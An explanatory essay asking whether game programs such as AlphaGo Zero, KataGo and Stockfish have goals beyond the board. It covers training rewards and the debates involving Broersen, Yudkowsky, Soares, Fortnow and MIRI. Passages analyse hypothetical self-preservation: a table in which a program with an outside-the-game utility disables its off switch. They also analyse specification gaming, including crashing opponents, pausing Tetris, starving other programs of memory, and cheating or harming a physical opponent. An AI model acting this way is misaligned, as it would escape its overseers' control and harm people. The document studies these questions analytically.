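# Does Skill at Games Imply Goals or Strategic Understanding of the Physical World?

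## How a Go program works and what it is rewarded for

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successors play far better than human players.

DeepMind's Go programs can surround more of the board than the best human players they face. This raises the questions of whether they want territory, and whether they know anything about taking and holding ground that would be useful away from the board, such as in planning a military campaign. The same questions arise for chess programs, but Go is a convenient place to start because DeepMind published how its programs choose moves and what their training rewards, and much of the question about territory can be answered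 with arithmetic.

### The rules

A full-sized board has 19 lines in each direction, which cross at 361 points. On each turn a player puts one stone on an empty point or passes, and the stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a string. Under the American Go Association's rules, the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing string captures the whole string and removes it from the board. Players may not repeat an earlier position.

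The game ends when both players pass. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives a fixed bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. John Tromp's *The game of Go*, which contains the short rule set that DeepMind used to score its training games, explains that the fraction avoids ties. A finished game therefore has a winner and a margin, and a win by half a point is as much a win as one by a hundred.

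### From a position to a move

The 2016 version of AlphaGo used two neural networks, which are functions whose many adjustable numbers (parameters) are set during training. The neuroscientist Christof Koch described how they were trained in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016). A policy network learned to predict human players' moves from 30 million positions in 160,000 recorded games, then improved by playing against itself. A value network learned from another 30 million positions, taken from self-play, to estimate how likely a position was to lead to a win. The policy network reduced the number of moves to consider, and the value network made it unnecessary to follow every line of play to the end.

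AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, is a better example to examine because it is simpler and stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that it learned without any human games, used a single network to both suggest moves and evaluate positions, and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

The network's input is a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19 and filled with ones and zeros. Eight grids show the positions of the current player's stones, now and at each of the previous seven steps. Eight more show the same for the opponent. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The network needs the history because the rules forbid repeating earlier positions, and it needs the colour because komi is not visible on the board. It receives no other information about the situation,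 such as who the opponent is or what is at stake in the match.

The network computes two outputs from this input. The policy *p* is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. These 362 options are the network's action space, meaning the full set of moves it can output. The value *v* is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move, close to +1 when that player has nearly won and close to −1 when they have nearly lost. The network has no output for resigning, so a separate rule makes the program resign when the estimated values fall below a threshold.

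The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a tree search, which chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and comparing the positions they lead to. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Every simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves explored so far. At each position *s* on the way it takes the move *a* with the largest value of

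$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value the search has found so far beneath the move, *P* is the probability the policy gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all moves available at that position, and the constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how much the search explores. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the resulting *v* in the average for every move along the path.

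In an invented example, the search has made 100 tries from the current position and the constant is 1. A move in the corner has a probability of 0.30, and 60 tries have given it an average value of 0.20. Its total is 0.20 + 0.30 × 10/61, or about 0.25. A move in the centre has a probability of 0.05 and no tries, so its average counts as 0 and its total is 0.05 × 10/1 = 0.50. The search therefore tries the centre. If three tries there return an average of 0.10, the centre's total drops to about 0.23 and the search goes back to the corner. An unlikely move gets a few tries, and many more only if the results are good.

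After the last simulation the program compares the visit counts, and at full strength it plays the move with the most visits.

One part of the search involves no learning. To follow a line of play, the program must compute the board after each move. DeepMind's engineers supplied the exact rules for doing this, along with the list of legal moves in any position and the method for scoring a finished game.

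### What the training rewards

DeepMind started AlphaGo Zero from random parameters and had it play itself, 4.9 million times in about three days. When a game ends, the program counts the area, takes komi into account, and boils the outcome down to one number *z*, which is +1 for the side that won and −1 for the side that lost. Training then adjusts the parameters θ so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

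$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. If the network gave a position a value of 0.6 and the player to move went on to win, the term is 0.16. If that player lost, it is 2.56. The term with the logarithm pulls the policy *p* towards π, the proportions in which the search visited the moves. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network alone, which plays far below the level of the two combined. Training the network to copy the search therefore improves it, and the better network improves the next round of search. The term with θ only keeps the parameters from growing large.

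Area affects the reward only through the count that decides who won. A win by half a point and a win by 60 both give *z* = +1. A program trained on this signal becomes extremely good at surrounding area, because that is how one wins at Go, but once a win is safe, ten more points add nothing to its reward.

A choice between two moves brings out the difference. Move A wins 90% of the time, by half a point, and otherwise loses by half a point. Move B wins 80% of the time, by 20 points, and otherwise loses by 10. (The margins are idealised. With a komi of 7.5, every real margin ends in a half.) Under the win reward the two moves are worth

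$$A: 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8 \qquad B: 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

and the margins to expect from them are

$$A: 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = +0.4 \qquad B: 0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 10 = +14$$

AlphaGo Zero plays A if its estimates are accurate, whereas a program that maximised territory would play B, even though B doubles the risk of losing.

AlphaGo's play suggested that it favored a likelier win over a larger one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis told a press conference that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", whatever the size of the win. Koch had made the same observation a year earlier, with the example that AlphaGo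 would take a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by 50. The Ke Jie game is weak evidence by itself, since two evenly matched players who both fought for every point would also sometimes finish half a point apart. The loss function DeepMind published is better evidence, because it has no term for the margin.

The reward shaped the network during training, but whether the finished program has winning as a goal in any sense that matters is a separate question. During a match, the parameters stay fixed, and the program receives no +1 for beating Ke Jie. The values +1 and −1 appear only inside the search, when a simulation reaches the end of a game.

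In December 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) keeps the same loss function and gives a draw the value 0, so *v* estimates the expected outcome instead of the chance of a win. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture can play three such different games, and describes AlphaZero as the first program that was both general and strong.

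"General" here describes the training method. DeepMind trained a separate instance for each game, starting from random parameters each time, and gave each instance the rules of its own game. The chess instance assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves and the Go instance to 362, and neither can output a move in the other's game.

### A program that also counts points

The open-source program KataGo shows that designers can choose whether a Go program takes the margin of victory into account. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play and learns from games against itself. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, also trained its network to predict who will own each point on the board at the end of the game and what the final difference in score will be.

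Wu added these forecasts to speed up learning. If a player loses a game because the network misjudged one region of the board, the result alone doesn't identify that region, and the network needs many games to narrow it down. An ownership target locates the error in the region where the forecast was wrong. To measure the benefit, Wu repeated a shorter training run without the ownership and score targets. After the same amount of self-play, the network's Elo rating was 1,139 instead of 1,329 (a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time). He estimates that training without these targets takes about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

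Forecasting territory and being rewarded for it are separate matters, and the ownership forecasts belong only to the forecasting. The search makes no attempt to increase the number of points that the network marks as its own. What the search does maximise, for a final score difference *x*, is

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + w \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

where sign(*x*) is the familiar +1 or −1 for the result, *b* is the width of the board, and *w* is a weight that Wu set at 0.5 and lowered to 0.4 after two days of training. The centre *x*₀ is the score difference that the network expects when the search begins. The arctangent curve is steep near *x*₀ and flattens out far from it, so a likely gain of a few points counts for something while an improbable gain of 80 counts for little more than one of 40.

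One can put moves A and B through this formula, treating their outcomes as known exactly (KataGo itself works from a forecast average and spread):

| What the program maximises | Move A | Move B | It plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Expected margin only | +0.4 | +14 | B |
| KataGo's formula, *w* = 0.5, *x*₀ = 0 | 0.81 | 0.78 | A |
| KataGo's formula, *w* = 0.5, *x*₀ = 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 | B |
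| KataGo's formula, *w* = 0.4, *x*₀ = 10 | 0.68 | 0.66 | A |

If the network predicts an even game, KataGo plays safe. If it predicts a 10-point win, a half-point win is scored as nine and a half points short, and the choice depends on whether *w* is 0.4 or 0.5. The score term can add or subtract at most *w*, while the gap between winning and losing is 2, so no amount of territory makes up for turning a certain win into a certain loss.

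KataGo thus comes somewhat closer than AlphaGo Zero to a program that plays for territory, and a constant in the code sets how close. Wu designed it this way to make it more useful for analysing human games and for playing games with a handicap. Volunteers were still training KataGo in September 2026, according to its project site.

### What "mastery" runs together

The titles of DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both begin with "Mastering". The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the program as having a "sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", including influence and territory. Words like "mastering" and "understanding" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

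Game competence is the ability to choose moves that win a given game, measured by results against opponents. The 100–0 score against the earlier AlphaGo is one such measurement. Such scores are relative to the opponents, and a program far stronger than any human can still fall short of perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) studies that gap using endgame puzzles for which a solver can find the best move exactly. KataGo has also lost to opponents that other researchers built to exploit its weaknesses.

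A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. The claim that a system has a goal can be about its behaviour alone, or about a mechanism inside it that represents the outcome and steers towards it. These two claims need different evidence. In the behaviourist sense, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite obstacles. Wanting in this sense does not imply feelings or inner states.

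A world model is an internal representation that tracks the state of an environment and predicts how actions change it. Any claim that a program has one must specify the environment. AlphaGo Zero's search predicts the effect of any move on the board without error, but it uses rules that engineers wrote, so its accuracy doesn't show what the network itself represents. KataGo's ownership forecasts are clearly predictions about the board. Neither program receives any input about the room where the match is played.

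Strategic understanding is knowledge of how to achieve aims against other actors, and it must be usable in situations unlike those in training. A military planner would need the program to have this understanding. Games of Go cannot measure it, however many the program plays, because they all resemble the situations it was trained on.

Skill at a game can exist without goals or strategic understanding. Chess programs such as Stockfish use an endgame tablebase, a precalculated table that gives the optimal move in every position with six pieces or fewer. In those positions, the table plays better than any world champion. But it is a list, and hardly anyone would say that it pursues checkmate or has knowledge it could apply to anything else. Conversely, an experienced general can understand strategy very well and still lose at Go to a child who has had a year of lessons.

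AlphaGo Zero lies between the table and the general. Unlike the table, it compares possible futures and picks among them, and it can handle positions that have never occurred. People disagree about how much of a goal, a world model or a grasp of strategy this involves.

### Three views

On one view, a game program has no goals beyond its board because it only selects moves in a mathematical structure that includes nothing outside the game.

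On another view, a strong player does pursue winning, at least in the behaviourist sense, but is harmless because it can pursue goals only within a very small domain.

A third view is that what works in games will carry over to problems in the world. Hassabis and Silver (2017) took this view in *AlphaGo's next move* when they retired AlphaGo from competition. They hoped to develop general algorithms that might one day help scientists find cures for diseases or invent new materials. Their hope was for the algorithms, which researchers can train afresh on each new problem. Expecting the trained Go player itself to help with such problems would be a much stronger claim.

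## The view that a game program has no goals beyond its board

Jan Broersen, who studies logic and AI at Utrecht University, argued in 2018 that a chess program cannot pursue anything outside chess. In his post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, he was responding to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had warned that a chess program might grab computing power or harm people to win.

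The people who build a chess program decide which strategies it can search through. Broersen calls this set the program's search space, which in this case is the game of chess. The builders also define success, but only for things inside that space. Stealing computing power isn't among the strategies the program can search, however clever it becomes. Broersen calls the idea that the program would step outside its search space to find that strategy "impossible by definition".

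AlphaGo Zero fits this description well. Its reward function scores only finished boards, so it is not defined for a game in which somebody unplugs the opponent's computer. On a faster machine, AlphaGo Zero could run a billion simulations per move instead of 1,600, but every one would still be a sequence of legal Go moves.

Broersen also doubts that current programs have goals at all. In his view, the designers have the goal of winning, and the program is their means of finding good moves. For the sake of argument, though, he lets AI researchers take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. His main point still holds, because even if one says that the program "wants" to win, it wants only a result in chess, and its search can aim at nothing else.

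Broersen concedes that a chess-playing algorithm may well find the tactics Omohundro feared if its designers give it actions beyond chess. His example is a military drone that can identify and kill combatants. Anyone who teaches such a drone chess, he writes, shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. He doesn't count this against his argument, because the designers widened the search space themselves.

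The concession means that "impossible by definition" shows only that a search won't find a tactic outside its search space. Somebody still has to find out what the space contains. This is easy for AlphaGo Zero, whose action space is a list of 362 options, but for a program that can write and run code, the list is far too long for anyone to read.

Even a system built for a simple game can allow tactics its designers did not foresee. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm produced a tic-tac-toe player that made the board so large that competing programs crashed trying to handle it. Broersen could correctly reply that this tactic was always in the search space, but that means the search space was larger than the game of tic-tac-toe, which the definition gave no one reason to expect.

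Broersen ends his post by asking what the search space of human intelligence might be, and he doubts that the question makes sense. A fully general space would have to be infinite in many dimensions, including concepts, time and experiences. If he is right, his argument can't reassure anyone about a fully general system, because nobody could say which tactics lie outside its space.

### The logical game and the physical game

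Broersen and Omohundro are partly talking about different games called "chess". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes them in *Logical game*, an entry in LessWrong's glossary. In a logical game, the rules are the laws of physics, and nothing exists except the board and two players. The players are "Cartesian", meaning that they choose moves from outside the game's universe and nothing in it can affect them except through the game. Bribing an opponent in logical chess is impossible, as is moving a rook diagonally, because the rules include neither action.

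A game played in the physical world involves a machine, an opponent, a scorer and a power supply, and someone could act on any of them. In *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, on the explanatory site Arbital, Yudkowsky lists ways to win a physical game of chess. A player could bribe the opponent with candy, drug or shoot them, switch the pieces while they look away, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In the most far-fetched example, the program turns a badly designed circuit into a radio, breaks into a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter program there.

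The list begins with a much more ordinary example, a legal move that is especially likely to fool this particular opponent. A player who chooses it for that reason is using a fact about the physical game, since logical chess has no facts about human psychology. The boundary between the two games is therefore different from the boundary between legal and illegal play.

Every real match is a physical game. Yudkowsky points out that even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls slightly on the Moon, so he uses logical tic-tac-toe as his example of an indisputably narrow domain. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in a hotel in Seoul, where a DeepMind employee placed the program's stones on the board. But AlphaGo's computation dealt only with the logical game, comparing sequences of moves that included nothing about the physical surroundings.

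Broersen's argument is sound for a program whose inputs, actions and measure of success all belong to the logical game. It applies to an actual machine only if the machine's effects on the physical game make no difference to what it learns. The crashed tic-tac-toe programs show that these effects can make a difference.

### What a chess bot leaves undone

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from behaviour instead of definitions. It responds to *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI that describes chess programs as trying to win. The post lists what one might expect of a bot that really tried to win, and notes that chess bots do none of it. A bot doesn't make illegal moves, or claim victory when its opponent makes one. It doesn't frustrate human opponents, bait weak ones into mistakes, or look for more games to win. It doesn't even know that the successive boards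 it receives come from the same game.

These omissions have different causes:

| What the bot doesn't do | Why it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Claim a win after an illegal move by the opponent | It has no output for making a claim |
| Make an illegal move itself | Its search considers only legal moves |
| Look for more games | It has no output for this and no information about other games |
| Bait a weak opponent | It has the moves for this, but its training or search usually assumes a strong opponent |

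A designer can make a game program bait its opponent without giving it goals beyond the board. The LessWrong discussion *shortform 2* distinguishes the best move in theory from the move that is hardest for a particular opponent to handle. A program that looks for the second kind of move would make a theoretical blunder against Stockfish if it knew that Stockfish would fail to punish it. The discussion gives a partial example in LeelaQueenOdds, a chess bot that plays humans without its queen. It would usually lose to perfect play from that position, so it has to rely on its opponent's mistakes.

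The other omissions are harder to interpret, because observers can learn little about a system's aims from the absence of actions it cannot take. A prisoner who plays chess by post can't bribe a referee or look for a tournament, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't care about winning. Her letters, or what she does after her release, can provide other evidence of her aims, whereas a chess engine does nothing except choose moves. In the behaviourist sense, then, the list does show that the engine doesn't want to win the physical game, because it won't bring about a win there when it meets obstacles such as a person swapping the pieces. The list doesn't show whether the engine wants to win the logical game, where it overcomes every obstacle that the rules allow.

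Another reason the author finds it odd to say that a bot tries to win is that the bot gets no reward for winning after training. This reason is weaker, because a homing missile gets no reward for hitting its target either, yet it turns to follow an aircraft that swerves. Whether a system steers towards an outcome depends on how it works now, and reward is only one way it might have come to work like that.

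### Goals that differ only off the board

The post's most important claim concerns utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. The author accepts that a chess bot optimises winning, or something close to it, when only legal moves are considered. But many utility functions match on legal moves and differ on everything else, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in the real world. The author sees no mechanism that would lead training to pick out those few.

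One can make this claim exact. Let *w* be the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Let *g* be something outside the game, for instance whether the computer is still running tomorrow (1 if it is, 0 if not). Suppose a program maximises

$$U = w(\text{board}) + c \cdot g(\text{world})$$

The number *c*, which has nothing to do with the constants in AlphaGo Zero's formulas, sets how much the outside matter counts. With *c* = 0 the program cares only about the game. With a positive *c* it also wants the computer to keep running, and with a negative *c* it wants the computer off. The value to expect from a move *a* is

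$$E[U \mid a] = E[w \mid a] + c \cdot E[g \mid a]$$

If no legal move changes *g*, then *E*[*g* | *a*] is the same for every legal move, and it cancels when the program compares two of them:

$$E[U \mid a] - E[U \mid a'] = E[w \mid a] - E[w \mid a']$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain *c*, so programs with *c* = 0, *c* = 5 and *c* = −5 would all choose the same moves and win the same games. Training that responds only to moves and results can't favour any of them.

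The two Go moves from the earlier example had values of 0.8 and 0.6 under the win reward. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of still running tomorrow with either move. Suppose also that the program can take an action X, available only in the physical game, that disables its off switch. This makes the computer certain to be running tomorrow but distracts the program enough to lower the value of its game to 0.7.

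| *c* | Move A | Move B | Action X | Best legal move | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | A | A |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.7 | A | X |
| −5 | −3.7 | −3.9 | −4.3 | A | A |

All three programs play move A when they have only legal moves. Once action X is available, any program with *c* above 1 takes it. An observer could not have predicted this from watching a million games of Go.

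Setting *c* to 0 doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because *w* can be extended in more than one way. One version of *w* might count a win whenever the enemy king is in checkmate, while another might also require that both players reached the position by legal moves. The two versions agree on every legal game of chess, but a program with the first version would have a reason to switch the pieces if it could.

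Rohin Shah argues more broadly in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that an agent's intelligence alone is not enough to infer that it has goals. He accepts that facts about how people build agents could support the inference. A game program's results would not provide those facts.

If the argument from underdetermination is right, we can't infer from a program's victories that it wants victory in the world. But the argument supports *c* = 0 no more than *c* = 5, so by itself it can't show that a program has no goals beyond its board.

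### Whether training could favour one of them

When several functions fit the training results equally well, a training method may still produce some of them more often than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. This bias is the obvious candidate for a reason to prefer one value of *c*.

For a game engine, the bias seems to be towards computations about the board. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that any neurons a network spent on the real world would be wasted, because they could not be used to work out chess moves. AlphaGo Zero's loss function includes a small pressure against waste, in the term that keeps parameters from growing large. If a parameter has no effect on the network's predictions, that term multiplies it by a number slightly below 1 at every training step, so it shrinks towards zero. But a single parameter usually contributes to many computations, so a useless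 computation can survive if it shares parameters with a useful one.

Even if networks tend to learn simple patterns, it doesn't follow that a game program would learn "do whatever wins" rather than "do whatever wins, by legal moves, on this board". The first rule is simpler in English, for a reader who already knows about things outside the game, such as referees and power supplies. A network that receives only the positions of stones would have to learn about those things from nothing before it could use that rule.

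If two games of Go reach the same position by the same recent moves, one in a quiet laboratory and the other in a building on fire, AlphaGo Zero's 17 input grids hold the same ones and zeros, so the network's outputs are also the same. The network can't compute whether the computer will be running tomorrow, because none of its inputs depend on that.

At most, the network could contain a guess about *g* based on the board. If the guess were the same for every board, it would add the same amount to every move and wouldn't affect which one the program chose. If the guess varied, the program would sometimes give up a likely win for a move with a higher guess, and training would correct this. For a network like this, *c* = 0 and *c* = 5 describe the same machine, so it makes no sense to ask which is true.

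This result is stronger than the post's own argument and is the best case for the view that a Go program has no goals beyond its board. It has minor exceptions, because an opponent's moves carry some information about the opponent. A string of blunders, for example, suggests a beginner. But AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself, so it had no chance to learn what beginners are like. One commenter on the post adds that AlphaGo may have been too small to hold a complex picture of the world, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that it had 8.2 million parameters. Size matters less here than input, since a far larger network would know no more about the building if it saw only the board.

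The assumption that no legal move changes *g* also needs qualifying, because choosing a move always uses electricity and memory. These effects matter if they feed back into the program's results. Participants in online discussions of AI safety have described how this could happen with a program like AlphaZero, whose search stores a growing tree of positions. If the engineers forgot to limit the tree's size, the computer could run out of memory, and the operating system may then shut down another program to free space. The search would have more room, find better moves and win more often. Training would reinforce whatever style of play led to the large trees, so the program would in effect learn to play in a way that gets other programs shut down.

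The scenario is hypothetical. It depends on a missing memory limit, and AlphaZero's network might never pick up the benefit, which could be lost in the noise of training. Even if the network did pick it up, the program would have no representation of the other software and would place no value on shutting it down. In the formula, *c* would still be 0, but *w* would now depend on something outside the board. The program would have a habit that could do damage in the world even though it had no goal about the world.

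However, a system that also takes in information about the world can compute *g*, so different values of *c* describe different machines, even though they would play the same legal games. The argument from waste is also much weaker for such a system, which already has a picture of the world for other purposes. The post's author expects that a language model trained to play chess would still acquire no desire to win, since chess training wouldn't reward one. That is a prediction about training, which neither Broersen's definition nor the algebra above can establish.

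### The view that computers want nothing

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, makes a more general denial in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He was responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. Fortnow objects to their reasoning about AI as though it had preferences.

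Fortnow thinks of all computing in terms of the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a device that reads and writes symbols by following a fixed set of simple instructions. The device has no desires. Fortnow grants that its behaviour can be impossible to predict. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that no general method can determine from any program's code whether its output will have a given property, unless the property is trivial. But he warns against treating this unpredictability as evidence of agency. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

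Fortnow denies that any program wants anything, whatever actions it can take. Broersen would treat a chess engine and a chess-playing drone very differently, because the drone's search space includes killing. On Fortnow's view, giving the engine a body and a weapon still wouldn't make it want anything.

Readers of Fortnow's post asked in the comments whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, then following simple instructions at a low level must be compatible with having desires at a higher one. Otherwise, Fortnow needs to explain the difference, which he doesn't do in the post. Another difficulty is that "want" has more than one meaning. Fortnow may be right that no program has desires as people do, but wanting in the behaviourist sense doesn't require them. A Turing machine can want something in this sense just by following instructions, and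 AlphaGo Zero does so on the board whenever it finds a way to win from a position it has never seen. Attributing this behaviour to its training explains where it came from but doesn't make it any less reliable.

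## The view that a strong player pursues winning and is harmless because its domain is small

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI agree with Broersen that a chess program is harmless, but for a different reason. They think a strong player does pursue winning, in the sense that it keeps steering the game towards a win whatever its opponent does, but is harmless because it can only make moves. They expect a system with the same persistence and a wider domain to be dangerous.

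### Explaining moves by the win they lead to

During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) compared its play with the history of computer chess in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. People could explain an early chess program's moves by its habits. One program moved its queen too often, and another didn't understand how to play in the centre. As the programs improved, these explanations stopped helping people predict the next move. A human master's best way to predict a modern program's move is to ask which move will lead to a win.

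If a commentator is 60% confident that the winning move is in the corner, then on Yudkowsky's account she should also be 60% confident that the program will play there. She could justify a different figure only if she knew of a flaw in the program's play, and she knows of none if the program is strong enough. Yudkowsky compares such a program to a time machine that looks into the future and outputs a move that is followed by a win. Real programs are worse than that, but a person without a computer can't predict where they will fall short.

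AlphaGo seemed a striking example because its moves often made little sense as attempts to take territory or get ahead on points. Professionals thought Lee Sedol was level or leading in games he went on to lose.

Yudkowsky was making a claim about AlphaGo's behaviour and how people should predict it, not about a mechanism inside it. An endgame tablebase also passes his test, since it always gives a move that leads to the best possible result. Anyone who uses "want" in the behaviourist sense can accept that both want to win, but a reader who thinks that a table pursues nothing will need evidence other than behaviour before agreeing that AlphaGo pursues winning.

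Yudkowsky wrote the piece after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. After AlphaGo lost the fourth, he added a note that the loss "at least partially invalidated" what he had written. He had suspected that positions that looked even hid a steadily growing advantage, but now allowed that they might come from a quirk of the search method. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing many odd moves that were too good for people to understand and a few that were simply bad. He still thought his argument held for chess, where programs had been far better than human players for years.

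The correction limits what we can conclude about Go from the argument. Someone who knows about a bug in a program can predict moves that don't lead to a win, so in some positions the bug explains the program's play better than the aim of winning does. KataGo's losses to opponents built to exploit its weaknesses are similar exceptions.

Yudkowsky also considered whether AlphaGo was hiding its strength from Lee, and thought it probably wasn't. AlphaGo had trained against itself and predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing another AlphaGo, so it probably had no model of humans and no way to tell that it was playing one.

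### Long tasks and wanting

Language models in 2023 showed little sign of wanting anything, and they were bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Nate Soares argued that year that these were more or less the same fact. The world is large and plans often go wrong, so a system that switched to something new after every setback would rarely finish a long task. A system that does finish such tasks has to keep returning to some target, which Soares calls wanting "in the behaviorist sense".

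He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start to say that it wants to, even if they knew nothing about its internal workings.

Soares argues that wanting comes in degrees and that chess programs want to some degree, because a program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate. Soares also claims, with less argument, that a system may end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want things like good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control.

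A reader objected that a chess program doesn't want to win even in the behaviourist sense, because it does nothing to stop someone who flips the board over, swaps pieces mid-game or refuses to carry out its moves. The reader argued to Soares that either this program counts as wanting to win, and wanting is no guide to how a system will behave in the real world, or a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

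Another participant replied that training limits what a chess program can know and learn to value, and that within those limits one can describe it as wanting to win.

In the terms used earlier, the program wants to win the logical game but not the physical one. But once wanting is tied to the obstacles a system can overcome, Soares's claim is close to true by definition, as he partly admits. The part that isn't true by definition concerns systems that can overcome many kinds of obstacles in the physical world. The question for those systems is whether a person trying to stop them would be another obstacle to overcome.

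The participant who made the reply imagined such a system, trained on everything people have recorded, allowed to output any text, and then put under extreme pressure never to lose at chess. It might find ways to avoid losing by acting on the world outside the game. The objector expected the result to be an ordinary language model that was also very good at chess. The participant later conceded that the system might refuse to play, and someone else pointed out that this is the surest way never to lose. A Tetris-playing program had once similarly paused the game to avoid losing.

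Another objection to Soares is that if a system finds good ways to achieve whatever its user asks for, the user can ask for something else. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on aims that people can't change or test, and skill at long tasks doesn't obviously produce such aims. An engineer could make Stockfish look for ways to lose by reversing the sign of every score in its search, and Stockfish would do nothing to prevent the change. One answer is that the aim may belong to a larger system. A language model might have no lasting aim of its own, but a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards some outcome pursues that outcome persistently.

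### What MIRI's chess example is meant to prove

MIRI's *The Problem*, the 2025 essay that provoked *Chess bots do not have goals*, applies Soares's argument to Stockfish. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently modifying the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, and says this doesn't require humanlike desires or emotions. No opponent can persuade Stockfish to go easy out of mercy or fairness. If an opponent spoils its plan, it immediately makes a new one. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as behaving this way, so AI that becomes good at long projects will also be goal-oriented in this sense.

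The definition is open to the objection about flipped boards, because Stockfish persistently modifies only the position on a board. A MIRI employee who worked on the essay explained that the example was meant only to counter two claims that members of the public often make, that AI will never outdo people at cognitive tasks and that it will never be able to pursue a goal robustly over a long time. The employee argued that if a program can be superhuman at a game with *n* variables, it is plausible that one could in principle be superhuman at a game with 100*n*. The employee had never heard anyone at MIRI say that a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation.

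One counterexample can refute the claim that something never happens, but it gives little idea of what happens in other domains. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, and both players can see the whole position. Most long projects have none of these features and involve more variables.

### Why a small domain is safe

The same employee said that chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, not because they lack goals. If a system has few possible outputs, people can list them all in advance and check whether any could do serious harm. As with Broersen's search space, this is feasible for a chess engine but not for a system that can write code.

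The number of outputs matters less than what they are connected to. A system with two outputs, one of which launches a missile, has a tiny action space and is still dangerous. A language model often picks each fragment of text from a list of around 100,000, only about 20 times as long as AlphaZero's list of 4,672 chess moves. But a long series of those fragments can be a working computer program or a letter to a bank, while chess moves can only make up a game of chess.

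*Rich domain*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a more exact account of what makes a domain small. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it for all the best strategies and their knowledge of its mechanics doesn't let them set absolute limits on what could happen in it. Chess and Go meet the first condition because they have far too many positions to search, but they fail the second because their rules are complete and no series of moves in logical Go can affect anything outside the game. The entry ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go, although a child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

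### The stadium builder

MIRI's argument starts with systems that complete long, difficult projects, then moves to goal-oriented systems in general, and concludes that they will treat people who get in their way as obstacles. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a critic's post, objects to the move from those particular systems to the general class.

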